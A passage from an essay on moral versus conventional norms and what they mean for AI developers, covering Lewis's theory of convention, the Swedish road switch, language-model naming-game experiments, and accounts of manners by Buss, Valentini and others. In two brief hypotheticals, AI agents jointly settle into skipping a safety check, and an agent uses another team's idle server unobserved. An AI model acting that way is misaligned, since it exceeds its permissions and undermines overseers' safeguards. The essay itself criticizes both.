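Sackris thinks this debate should end, and argues that people draw no meaningful distinction between moral and conventional offenses. If they did, he says, moral judgments should look different from other judgments in the brain, and on his reading of the research they don't. Joshua Greene, who studies the neuroscience of moral judgment, concludes that his field does not study a distinctive set of processes. The one brain-imaging study of the distinction that Sackris knows of found that people use largely the same brain areas to judge both kinds of offense.

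The first step is the weak one, because the difference between an illegal chess move and a foolish one is real whether or not a player has a separate brain area for recognizing each. Shared brain processes count against Turiel's claim that there are distinct cognitive domains, but not against the simpler claim that people give different answers about hitting and pajamas.

Sackris also makes arguments that don't depend on brains. He argues that the support for Turiel's criteria is circular, because Turiel took them from philosophers, and philosophers then cited him as proof that the criteria were right. He also uses a suggestion by Quintelier and Fessler that undermines even the answers that fit Turiel's pattern. A participant who says that hitting would be wrong in another country may expect every country to have a custom against it. On that reading, she thinks that all norms depend on custom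 and that this custom is universal. The standard question about other places can't distinguish her from someone who thinks hitting is wrong whatever the custom, unless the interviewer specifies that the other country accepts hitting.

Sackris would give up a theory about how people form judgments. He still accepts that people treat some norms as more important than others, and that calling some of them moral can be useful in conversation. His conclusion does not affect the question that matters to an AI developer, which is whether the reason for a rule still applies in another country.

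### What a local survey can tell a developer

Suppose a company surveys teachers in several countries before deciding whether its classroom assistant may recommend spanking. In one country, most teachers say that spanking is wrong if the school forbids it and fine if the school allows it. People say the same about wearing pajamas to school. But permission removes the whole objection to pajamas, and a spanking still hurts the child when the school allows it. If ordinary judgments of harm shift with place and authority, a survey of local opinion cannot by itself show that a norm is a convention. The company also has to find out what the objection to the act is and whether permission removes it.

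It could at least describe the circumstances fully and ask separately whether the act is wrong, whether the person who did it is to blame, and what people in that place think of the act. It should ask pupils as well as teachers.

Even a perfect survey would not show that a harmful act is permissible wherever people accept it. The 11% who approved of ancient slavery were reporting an opinion, which has no bearing on how much the slaves suffered. If, as the evolutionary explanation holds, people react mildly to distant wrongs because condemning them brings little benefit, their mild reaction is not evidence that those wrongs are less bad. Distance also depends on who is judging, since a wrong that is remote for a Californian taking a survey is not remote for its victim.

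## Arbitrariness and coordination: what makes a norm a convention

A survey of local opinion can't settle whether a rule is a convention, so a developer also needs to know what a convention is. The most influential account is in the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), which drew on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

### Lewis's definition

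Lewis started from coordination problems, situations in which people gain by acting alike or compatibly and could do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and don't mind whether they eat at Luigi's or Fabio's. Each should go wherever the other is going, but neither can tell from that which restaurant to choose. If they face this problem every week and settle into meeting at Luigi's, they have a convention.

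Lewis's final definition, which Southwood and Eriksson quote in *Norms and Conventions* (2011), applies to regularities in how a group behaves in some recurring situation. A regularity is a convention if it meets five conditions, which British driving illustrates:

1. Almost everyone conforms. British drivers keep left.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform. A driver entering a blind bend assumes that oncoming cars will be on their own left.
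3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. All drivers would rather match than collide.
4. Almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, provided that almost everyone does. A driver wants to keep left herself, and she wants the stranger coming toward her to keep left too.
5. There is an incompatible regularity that people would feel the same way about if it were in force. If almost everyone in Britain kept right, drivers would want the next driver to keep right as well.

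Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

A convention must have an alternative, so things that everyone does anyway, such as eating and sleeping, are not conventions. People must also want others to conform, so it is not a convention when commuters all take the fastest road into town, since each of them would be happier if the rest went another way.

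### The driving game

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. In each cell, driver A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B keeps left. If A keeps left, she gets 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff is *p*. If she keeps right, it is 1 − *p*. Keeping left is therefore better when *p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/2. Since *p* is close to 1 in Britain and close to 0 in France, the same reasoning leads a driver to keep left in Britain and right in France.

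Now suppose that matching on the left has a payoff of 2, perhaps because the country's cars suit it, while matching on the right still has a payoff of 1. Keeping left has an expected payoff of 2*p* and keeping right still has 1 − *p*, so left is better whenever *p* exceeds one third. If A thinks that only one driver in five keeps left, she should keep right, for an expected payoff of 0.8 against 0.4, although everyone would do better if they all kept left. A group can thus be stuck with the worse of two conventions even when each member chooses sensibly.

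Sweden was in roughly this position until 1967, with the sides reversed. Swedes kept left, although their neighbors in Norway and Finland kept right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. If it was worth 2 for both drivers to keep right, 1 for both to keep left, and 0 to mismatch, a Swedish driver should have changed sides only if she thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that the next car would be on the right, and on an ordinary day that chance was close to zero.

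About 83% of Swedish voters rejected switching to the right-hand side of the road in a 1955 referendum. Parliament decided on the switch anyway in 1963, and the authorities then had to get every driver to expect every other driver to switch at the same moment. Early on Sunday, September 3, 1967, they kept most private traffic off the roads. Drivers who were out had to stop at 4:50, move to the right-hand side and wait there until 5:00, when the excellent reason they'd had to keep left at 4:45 no longer applied.

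### Two tests

Lewis's definition is too elaborate to apply in full to every feature of a chatbot, but we can check most of it by asking whether another rule would have worked as well and whether the reason to comply would disappear if other people stopped complying.

A convention has to be arbitrary, in that a different rule would have served as well, and people's reason for following it has to depend on others following it too. Someone who brushes her teeth before breakfast could as well do it afterward, but her reason for brushing has nothing to do with when other people brush, so this is only a habit. The economist Robert Sugden describes two academics who swap houses for their sabbaticals. Each has a reason to look after the other's house only as long as the other does the same, but their arrangement is cooperation for mutual benefit and not a convention, because leaving the houses in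 a mess would not have served them as well.

| Rule | Would another rule have served as well? | Does the reason vanish if others stop? | Convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the day before the month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give distances in miles | Nearly | Yes | Mostly |
| Robots pass people on the right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do not steal | No | No | No |

A British reader takes 03/04 to mean April 3, and an American takes it to mean March 4. Some programmers prefer to put the year first so that dates sort correctly. But an assistant that used its own preferred order in a country with a different one would only make people miss appointments. Like a Swedish driver in 1966, it can't improve the convention by itself. If the assistant doesn't know where its reader is, it can write out the month, which works under either convention.

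The choice of units is less arbitrary, because metric units are easier to convert. Some philosophers conclude that arbitrariness comes in degrees. Cailin O'Connor measures it by how likely a given outcome was to emerge, and expects almost everything to be at least slightly conventional. Units meet the second test more clearly, since an American cook needs Fahrenheit to match American ovens and recipes. An assistant may vary the unit by place but not the temperature, so if it switches to Celsius, it has to convert 350°F to about 177°C. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a missed conversion. One team's software supplied figures in pound-force seconds, and another's expected newton-seconds.

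When a delivery robot meets a pedestrian in a corridor, they can pass on either side as long as both expect the same one. The group that shares a convention may be smaller than a country. People on escalators stand on the left in Tokyo and on the right in Osaka, so a robot with a single setting for Japan could get in the way in one of them. The robot still has to stop for a pedestrian on the "wrong" side, because the rule against running into people is not a convention.

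The rule against theft fails both tests. A rule that let people take whatever they liked would not have served as well, and theft would still leave the victim poorer even if everyone else stole. Local rules partly determine what counts as the victim's property, but she suffers a real loss under any of them.

Both tests concern the situation that a rule deals with, whereas Turiel's interview concerns what people believe about the rule. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members would presumably tell an interviewer that people everywhere ought to speak it. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, because they could have learned a different one with similar effort and it would have done much the same job. He meant this as an objection to Lewis, who required people to know that they had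 an alternative. It is a good objection, and it applies to software teams too. An engineer who has never seen the day written before the month may not realize that her own format is a convention.

The philosopher Seumas Miller criticizes the first test, using Rousseau's example of hunters in a forest. Two hunters who both go after a stag get 2 each. A hunter who goes after hares gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who goes after a stag alone gets nothing. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance of the other joining in is, again, more than one half, so it depends on what others do. Hunting hares would not have served as well, but Miller thinks that hunting stag could still be a convention. For deciding what an AI may vary by place, the stricter test seems better. If one group has found a clearly superior rule, an assistant has some reason to mention it to people elsewhere, which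 it does not have for date formats.

### Does etiquette solve any problem?

Much of what people ordinarily call convention doesn't look like coordination. Wayne Davis points out that fashions in clothing solve no coordination problem, since people don't usually care how others dress. In *Morality, convention and conventional morality* (2017), Joseph Heath argues that Turiel's idea of convention is so narrow that most social norms, including the standard rules of etiquette, fall outside it into a mixed category. Heath would call many of them "norms with conventional elements".

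Etiquette often works as a set of signals, and Lewis showed that signaling is a coordination problem. In his example, a sexton hangs one or two lanterns in a church tower to tell Paul Revere whether British soldiers are coming by land or by sea. One lantern could mean land and two sea, or the reverse, as long as both men use the same code. Similarly, a thank-you note after a dinner party signals gratitude only if guest and host both understand it that way. Where guests telephone instead, the lack of a note doesn't signal ingratitude. The way guests thank a host is therefore arbitrary, even though their wish to do so isn't.

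This answer doesn't cover every case, since it is hard to say what pupils coordinate by not wearing pajamas to school. The rule still passes both tests, because neither requires a coordination problem. Other clothes would have done as well, and if the whole school wore pajamas, nobody would have much reason to refuse. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf revise Lewis's definition in a similar way, mainly by dropping the condition that people want others to conform.

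Ruth Millikan holds that a convention is any pattern that people copy largely because there is a precedent for it. Eating with chopsticks or a fork is a convention in this sense. Parents also teach children to loosen a stuck lid under hot water, but that isn't a convention, because the trick works and people anywhere might discover it. Millikan's account explains how a rule about school clothes can last for generations without benefiting anyone. It also gives an assistant no reason to recommend such a rule to people who don't already have it.

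Other conventions define an activity. Marmor (1996) argues in *On convention* that the problem a coordination convention solves can be stated without mentioning the convention. Drivers would need to avoid collisions even if they had never settled on a side of the road, but nobody needed a rule for moving bishops before chess existed. Conventions like the rules of chess constitute a practice and help to determine what is worth doing in it. There is no clear answer to whether another rule for bishops would have served as well, because it would have made a different game.

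Such conventions depend on the activity rather than the country. A user in Brazil who asks for a Shakespearean sonnet wants fourteen lines, just as a user in England does, so an assistant that adapted the form to the user's country would have misunderstood the request.

### Where the "ought" comes from

Lewis described a convention in terms of what people do, expect and prefer, without saying that they ought to do anything. Margaret Gilbert objected that this leaves out something essential. In her example, a circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes even though few of them still send any. On Lewis's account, the convention has lapsed, whereas Gilbert thinks it still exists and the friends are ignoring it.

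Gilbert proposed that a convention is a principle that people have jointly accepted. Traveling companions, unlike strangers who share a seat on a train, have a commitment to each other, so if one falls behind, the other is responsible for helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on her view, people who share a convention are related in a similar way, so each has standing to complain when another breaks it. This explains why a Japanese host may feel let down when a Japanese guest forgets to take off his shoes, but merely amused when a foreigner forgets. Gilbert's theory doesn't settle whether an AI system counts as a party to a convention or an outsider.

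Lewis had anticipated the complaint and argued that conventions tend to become norms. Someone who drives on the wrong side, for example, acts against her own preferences and everyone else's, so others will tend to reproach her. Gilbert replied that this tendency is not enough to make normativity part of what a convention is.

Southwood and Eriksson avoid the dispute by separating conventions from norms. On their account, a convention is only a regularity, which helps people coordinate, while a norm is a principle that a group accepts, which makes its members accountable to one another. Australians regularly drive on the left, and they also accept a rule that one must. Either can exist without the other, so a developer who has records of how fast people in an office answer messages still can't tell whether anyone would blame a slow colleague.

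The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes conventions from more demanding social norms. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she bases both on conditional preferences, meaning that people want to conform if they expect enough others to. Conforming to a convention, such as a traffic rule or a rule of etiquette, doesn't conflict with self-interest. A social norm often requires people to give something up, for example by sharing food or returning a favor. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, repaired their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer to help and be owed something in return. Other anthropologists have disputed Turnbull's account. If he was right, the Ik had a norm of repaying help but avoided situations in which they would have to follow it, so a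 record of their behavior would not have shown the norm.

Bicchieri's account also shows why the second test isn't enough to identify conventions. When others stop following a costly social norm, the reason to follow it may disappear too. She adds that moral rules don't necessarily depend on expectations about others. A person holds honesty as a moral rule if they would keep telling the truth among liars, but not if they are honest only on condition that others are.

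A draft by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) rejects explanations of social norms based on attitudes or practices. They hold that a process of "social norming" creates a norm's requirement and that the attitudes typically follow. If so, a survey of attitudes measures a norm's effects.

Southwood's own proposal, in the *Mind* article *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, is the most useful of these for interpreting interviews. He classifies judgments by the role that social practices play in their grounds. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, explains that a judgment is conventional if the person, when pushed for her reasons, would inescapably refer to a social practice. The judgment can still be moral if a practice matters only because it triggers some other principle, as the French practice of driving on the right does for a driver who keeps right to avoid killing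 anyone.

This works better than Turiel's questions for the Norwegian who thinks that the duty to look after elderly parents binds only Norwegians. An interviewer has to ask her why she thinks so. Her judgment is conventional if her reason is that this is how Norwegians do things, but it may well be moral, even though it doesn't apply abroad, if her reason is that Norwegian parents have planned their old age around their children's help and would suffer without it.

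### Conventions among language models

None of these theories predicts which of several possible conventions a group will adopt. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York if the two could not communicate, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Lewis thought that groups often begin with an option that stands out in this way, while the philosopher Brian Skyrms argues that chance can be enough to settle which convention a group adopts.

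Groups of AI systems can form conventions too. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 copies of one language model play a naming game. The program repeatedly picked two copies at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see the results of its own last five turns but was not told that it belonged to a group. As in the driving game, the best choice was whatever the partner was most likely to pick.

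Every group settled on a single name. Three of the four models (two versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did so by the fifteenth group-wide round, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 also reached agreement in groups of 200, and when choosing from all 26 letters. With 26 letters, it always settled on A, which individual copies strongly preferred from the start, much as Schelling's subjects preferred Grand Central.

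In games with only two names, Q and M, all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 copies ended up using M, even though copies chose it 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The preference appeared during play. A copy almost always repeated its choice after a match and switched after a clash. But after two clashes in a row, a copy that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. That asymmetry was enough to decide the outcome for the whole group, though a company that tested single copies for bias would have found none.

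The researchers then tested how firmly the conventions held by starting with groups in full agreement on one name and adding copies that always used the other. The table gives the smallest number of these committed copies that converted everyone else. The "favored" name is the one that groups of that model tended to adopt.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the favored name | To overturn the other name |
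|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The figure is zero because Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favored name without any pressure. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention.

A fifth of a group can overturn a convention, even though switching in the driving game requires a chance of more than one half that the other driver has switched. This is partly because players have short memories. Suppose that each ordinary player copies the majority of its last five partners. If 5 of its 23 possible partners are committed to the new name, there is about a 7% chance that at least three of the last five were. The few players who see such a majority switch, which makes the new name more common and leads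 others to switch. In a large group, this rule eventually converts everyone. The models did not follow exactly this rule, as their lopsided responses to failure show, but the new name probably spread among them in a similar way.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found the same general pattern but not the human numbers. In one game, six committed agents took 162 interactions to overturn a convention held by all 24 agents. The researchers could estimate the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention for seven of twelve models, and none of those estimates fell within the 21 to 25% range they used as the human benchmark. Simulated groups are therefore a poor guide to how easily a human community would give up a convention.

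The models probably did not have conventions in Lewis's full sense. They conformed, and each did better by conforming if the others did. But Lewis also requires common knowledge of what the group does, and copies that don't know they belong to a group can hardly have that. The game also gave the copies no way to hold each other to account, so in Southwood and Eriksson's terms the groups had conventions but no norms.

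The experiments used arbitrary letters, random pairs and copies of a single model, and the four models Ashery and colleagues tested are now old. Still, companies increasingly have AI agents deal with one another across borders, for instance to book freight or arrange payments, and these agents might settle on a date format or unit that nobody chose. That would do little harm as long as software converted the result before a person had to read it. If the agents instead settled into skipping a safety check, their agreement would not excuse it, because skipping the check is not as good as making it, and the reason to make it remains when other agents stop.

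## Conventions that carry moral force

It can be wrong to break a rule even if the rule is arbitrary. A story in Herodotus's *Histories* (3.38) shows how. Darius, the king of Persia, asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They said they wouldn't do it for any sum. Then, while the Greeks listened through an interpreter, he asked some Callatians, an Indian people who did eat their dead fathers, what he would have to pay them to burn the bodies. They cried out and begged him not to say such things.

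Herodotus concluded that custom rules everyone and that only a madman would mock another people's laws. The Greeks and the Callatians disagreed about how a son shows respect to his father's body, but they seem to have agreed that he owes it, and both were horrified at the thought of taking money to withhold it. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that right and wrong are nothing but custom. Turiel would also have asked whether the Greeks thought it wrong for Callatians to eat their dead fathers, but Darius asked the members of each group only about their own.

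### One principle, two duties

The reasoning has three steps:

1. A general moral principle applies to everyone: treat the dead with respect.
2. A local convention fixes what counts as doing so. Greeks show respect by burning the body, and Callatians by eating it.
3. The resulting duty differs between the groups. A Greek son ought to burn his father's body, and a Callatian son ought to eat his.

A moralized convention is one whose content is arbitrary but which people have a moral reason to follow where it is in force. The principle that a son should respect the dead doesn't specify how, so he needs a custom to settle what he should do. Without the principle, the custom would be only a fact about what Greeks or Callatians do, and he would have no moral reason to follow it.

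The rule about which side of the road to drive on is also a convention with moral force, but driving on the wrong side can kill people whatever it means to them. Burning a Callatian's body wrongs his family only because of what burning means to them. It would mean the same to them if he had died abroad, so the relevant convention is the family's rather than that of the place where he died.

Queuing is a more everyday case. People who are waiting for something should get a fair turn. At a British bus stop, convention sets turns by order of arrival, so a newcomer ought to go to the back of the line. According to Valentini's *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Italians have no such norm at bus stops. Boarding first there doesn't take anyone's place, though elbowing a frail passenger aside would still be wrong. In Cuba, people often ask on arrival who is last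 and then wait wherever they like. An errand robot that relied on finding a visible line there would go straight to the counter, ahead of everyone waiting.

### Breaches that hurt indirectly

Turiel's interview does not clearly classify duties like these. Suppose a guest wears a swimsuit to a funeral. That would be fine in a country where mourners dressed that way, so the rule looks conventional. But a priest's permission wouldn't make it fine here, because the widow would still be hurt, so the rule also looks moral. Turiel called such cases second-order events, in which a breach of convention hurts people who hold to it. The harm is indirect because it depends on what the act means to them.

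Some adults do give this mixture of answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shaun Nichols (2002) found that American college students judged a breach of etiquette wrong regardless of authority, but not wrong everywhere. However, his example was a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it, and Nichols attributed the answers to disgust. A less disgusting kind of rudeness would better test whether people were thinking about the other guests.

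Some funeral rules are meant to prevent direct harm to the dead rather than to show respect. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar about an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The participants thought this was seriously wrong. Turiel's group replied that the participants believed the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation. If so, they would reject the three-step account of their own rule, because they believe the meal injures the father whether or not anyone takes offense. To them, the rule is no more arbitrary than a rule against poisoning him. An assistant that told a mourner the rule was her community's way of showing respect would be contradicting her religion.

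Heath holds that most etiquette falls between Turiel's two categories. *Morality, convention and conventional morality* adds that Turiel's scheme puts much of what philosophers call morality either between the categories as well or under convention. So philosophers can't cite Turiel, as many have, to show that moral rules differ fundamentally from social norms. Heath defends the view, common among anthropologists and sociologists, that moral rules are themselves a type of social norm.

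Even if Heath is right, and respect for the dead and the custom of burning them are both rules that a society happens to uphold, the principle may still be firmer than the custom. Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, separates the norms that a society accepts from the principles that it ought to accept. The rules of slavery are wrong even in a society that accepts them, and a rule against murder would be correct even if nobody enforced it. Heath's claim is about what kind of rule people uphold, while the three-step argument needs a principle that is correct.

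### Why should anyone comply?

In the early 1970s, the British philosopher Philippa Foot denied that etiquette by itself gives people reasons to act. She was examining Kant's distinction between hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do if they want something, and categorical ones, which apply whatever they want. Rules of etiquette look categorical. In her paper *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*, Foot imagines a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The member is resigning tomorrow and would happily cause a scandal, but the secretary doesn't have to withdraw the "should". Yet hardly anyone would think the rule gives this member a reason to obey.

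Foot then asked why morality should be different. If a rule can apply to someone without giving him a reason to follow it, a man who cares about nobody might see no more reason not to steal than most people see to answer a third-person invitation in the third person. She didn't conclude that morality is trivial, since she thought that someone who acts from concern for others could have every virtue. She later changed her mind. In a passage quoted in *Furthering Philippa Foot*, an online discussion of her work, she wrote that human beings can't get on without morality, which is why it is rational to follow morality but not "silly rules of etiquette".

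Her doubt about etiquette gives little reason to doubt moralized conventions. Someone who sees no value in rules about invitations may still owe his host a reply the host will recognize as polite, because he owes the host some consideration.

Buss (1999) argues in *Appearing Respectful* that politeness is part of treating people with respect. She thinks moral philosophers have mostly studied what she calls indirect acknowledgment, which means letting other people's interests limit what one does. She imagines a community in which everyone does this perfectly. A member could still stare into the distance or inspect her fingernails whenever someone spoke to her, treating that person as if his feelings didn't matter. In her view, people also have to acknowledge one another directly, and they do so through manners.

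This explains why manners can vary between groups and still be binding. A gesture expresses respect because a group has given it that meaning, and almost any gesture can be given it. Buss takes an example from the philosopher David Hume. A Spanish host leaves his house before his guest, to signify that the guest is now its master. Hosts in other countries go out last as a mark of deference, which might offend a Spanish guest. Buss therefore thinks a polite person should sometimes break her own code, when someone would mistake her courtesy for rudeness.

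The philosopher Dale Dorsey finds this approach strained. In *Doing What's Done* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, he observes that no sensible host would doubt her own worth because a foreign guest got the table manners wrong. He adds that a listener is welcome to cheer a solo by the jazz saxophonist Sonny Rollins but gets thrown out for cheering partway through a Chopin étude, despite admiring both musicians equally. Dorsey concludes that people have a reason to do what's done simply because it is what's done, and that this reason doesn't depend on morality.

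Neither example is as damaging as Dorsey suggests. Buss thinks people should feel guilty about bad manners when they don't care about appearing respectful, so she can reply that the foreign guest made an innocent mistake. Cheering in the middle of the étude drowns out music that other people came to hear. Dorsey may still be right about customs that no host would mind a visitor ignoring, such as which way to pass a dish, but the reason to follow those is very weak.

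The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of wrongness applies better to queues than to table manners. He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he adds a principle of established practices. It covers activities that need some rule, where nobody could reasonably reject any of several candidates. If a community has generally accepted one of them, it is wrong to break it merely for one's own convenience. For example, people waiting for a bus could fairly take turns by order of arrival or by drawing numbers. Once they have settled on order of arrival, a man in a hurry can't excuse jumping the queue by pointing out that other systems would also be fair.

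Valentini finds Scanlon's principle and several other accounts unsatisfactory. She wants to explain how the mere existence of a norm can create a duty, even when breaking it does no damage. In her example, the Rossi family borrow an absent neighbor's barbecue and pans at a campsite, then put everything back in order. The neighbor never finds out, and nobody loses anything. A rule that allowed harmless borrowing would have been just as acceptable, but Valentini thinks the Rossis did something slightly wrong.

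Her explanation starts from commitments, by which she means robust intentions, such as to practice a religion or keep a clean home. Respecting people as particular individuals involves respecting their commitments. A norm exists because enough people in some setting have committed themselves to it as a standard for everyone there, so anyone who ignores the norm ignores those people's commitments.

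Valentini adds three conditions. The commitments must be authentic, meaning people would stand by the norm on reflection and without the threat of penalties. They must also be morally permissible, and complying must not be too burdensome. The duty is stronger when a norm is more central to people's lives, so she thinks the duty not to swear in a sacred place is stronger than the duty to queue for a bus.

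One might object that Valentini's view creates too many duties, such as a duty to attend Mass because one's Catholic neighbors care deeply about it. Valentini answers that Catholic norms typically apply only to Catholics, and that a norm requiring everyone to practice Catholicism would be impermissible. Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts both that people have any duty to honor one another's convictions and that Valentini's conditions are informative. The second doubt is fair, because Valentini lets readers supply their own view of what is permissible, and the hard cases mostly depend on that view.

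The accounts differ most clearly on what to do when nobody is watching. Valentini feels obliged to take off her shoes in a Hindu temple even if they are brand-new and can't dirty the floor. If the temple is also empty, Buss's account gives a visitor little reason to remove them, since manners work through appearances and nobody is there to see. On Valentini's account, the obligation still holds because the worshippers' commitment continues while they are away.

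This difference matters for AI agents, which do much of their work unobserved. An agent that uses another team's idle server overnight and leaves it as it was is in the same position as the Rossis. If the office has a norm of asking first, Valentini's account implies the agent should ask.

### Conventions that express contempt

The three steps can also seem to produce a duty that nobody has. Buss describes a code that Brahmins in India followed until recently in dealing with Dalits, whom they regarded as untouchable. A Dalit speaking to a Brahmin had to replace "I" with a phrase such as "Your humble dog respectfully requests". Dalits also had to call their own children "calves" or something similar. Applied mechanically, the three steps would be that people should show one another respect, that this is the local way to show respect to a Brahmin, and that a Dalit therefore ought to call himself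 a dog.

Buss would fault the second step, because manners exist so that people can acknowledge one another's worth, and this code required Brahmins to insult Dalits and Dalits to agree that they deserved it. She calls it a code of bad manners as well as an immoral one. She doesn't object to every hierarchy, since students can address their teachers with extra deference without demeaning themselves.

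On Scanlon's principle, the code was never an acceptable option, because Dalits could reasonably reject it. Valentini argues that a commitment to segregating lower castes creates no duty, however sincerely held, because it denies people's equal standing. The same applies to a commitment to having Dalits call themselves dogs. If some Dalits seemed to support the code, Valentini would also ask whether they would have supported it without the threat of punishment.

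Dorsey's view has more difficulty here. If people have a reason to follow a custom simply because it is the custom, a Dalit had some reason to call himself a dog, even if better reasons outweighed it. It seems more plausible that his only reason was fear of what would happen if he refused.

Buss leaves some cases open, such as the code by which men, and only men, are expected to hold doors and pull out chairs for women. Critics think these gestures express the view that women are inferior, which would make them bad manners. Others agree that the code reflects and reinforces discrimination but think the gestures themselves are respectful. People who share the custom disagree about this, so a developer can't settle it by finding out what the custom is.

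A convention therefore binds people morally only if it is actually in force and following it is compatible with the equal worth of everyone it affects. Beyond that, the accounts set different conditions:

| Account | Why follow the convention? | When does it not bind? | Shoes off in an empty temple? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot (early view) | It serves something the person wants | When it serves nothing the person wants | Only if the visitor cares about what worshippers want |
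| Buss | It shows others that they matter | When it expresses contempt, or others will misread it | Little reason to |
| Scanlon | People need some rule, and they have accepted this one | When someone could reasonably reject it, or more than convenience is at stake | Yes, if temples need a rule of this kind |
| Valentini | Other people have committed themselves to it | When their commitment is inauthentic or impermissible, or complying costs too much | Yes |
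| Dorsey | It is what's done | He gives no test | Yes |

### When identical behavior is wrong

If a moral principle stays fixed while the act that satisfies it varies by place, an AI system that always performs the same act will sometimes break the principle. Identical behavior everywhere may therefore not be the safest policy for a company, even if it prevents accusations that the company treats some countries worse than others.

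Suppose a shopping agent sends chrysanthemums whenever a user asks it to thank a dinner host. In the United States, they are a cheerful autumn flower. In France, people put them on graves, so a host there may take them as a bad joke. The user owes the host respect, and the flowers arrive in the user's name, so we don't have to decide whether an AI system can itself owe anyone respect.

Names for groups of people can do more damage. "Coloured" is a census category in South Africa, and many South Africans use it for themselves, although others reject it. In the United States, it is an offensive word for Black people. A system with one rule for every country would either use the word and insult Americans, or block it and stop some South Africans from naming their own community. *The Etiquette of Equality* argues that disputes over symbolic slights to subordinated groups depend on the same basic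 kind of communication system as etiquette. That would explain why a word can be respectful in one country and demeaning in another.

This gives a system a reason to vary the flowers or the word, but not who deserves respect. An assistant drafting a letter for a Dalit tenant shouldn't add self-abasing phrases because earlier generations of landlords would have expected them. If the tenant asks for such phrases because he fears eviction, the assistant can help him, since the risk is his to judge, but it shouldn't tell him that he owes the landlord such language.

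## Purity and sanctity: moral norms or local customs?

The stories about whipping and bribery cast doubt on Turiel's account because some people excused harm. Other critics argued that people in much of the world also condemn acts that hurt nobody and consider them wrong everywhere. Most of their examples involve purity norms, which forbid acts concerning the body, food, sex or sacred things as defiling, whether or not they hurt anyone. If these critics are right, an AI system whose makers use harm to decide which norms are moral will misjudge some of the norms its users care about most.

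### The widow's fish

In *Culture and Moral Development*, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987) asked people in two places about 39 very short stories, using questions that resembled Turiel's. They interviewed 180 children and 60 adults in Hyde Park, the neighborhood around the University of Chicago. They interviewed the same number of Brahmins near a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, along with 120 people from castes that others regarded as untouchable.

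Both the Americans and the people in Bhubaneswar condemned a man who kicks a sleeping dog. But the Americans saw nothing wrong with a son in mourning who gets a haircut and eats chicken, or with a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. People in Bhubaneswar considered both to be serious wrongs and treated the rules against them as binding on everyone. They also rated many breaches of rules about food and dress as worse than acts that Turiel would call moral offenses. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that people there made little or no use of the idea of convention.

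Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in the same year that the Indian participants believed these acts did harm. People in Bhubaneswar thought of fish as a "hot" food that would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite. She might then sleep with someone and offend her dead husband's spirit, causing great suffering. On this reading, the Indians and the Americans agreed that a woman shouldn't injure her husband but disagreed about what injures him. They also noted that even Shweder's Americans gave few conventional answers, unlike the Americans in Turiel's own studies, so Shweder's questions may have been flawed.

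The point about the widow is a good defense of Turiel's psychology, but it is less useful to a developer who wants an assistant to follow a harm-based policy. The harm is to a spirit, and an assistant that counts only the harms its developers believe in will still treat the widow's diet as a matter of custom.

### Asking whether anyone was hurt

Jonathan Haidt tested the reply by inventing harmless acts and asking participants whether anyone was hurt. For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the wealthy south and Recife in the poor northeast. In each city, half were university students or private-school children, and half were poorer adults or public-school children.

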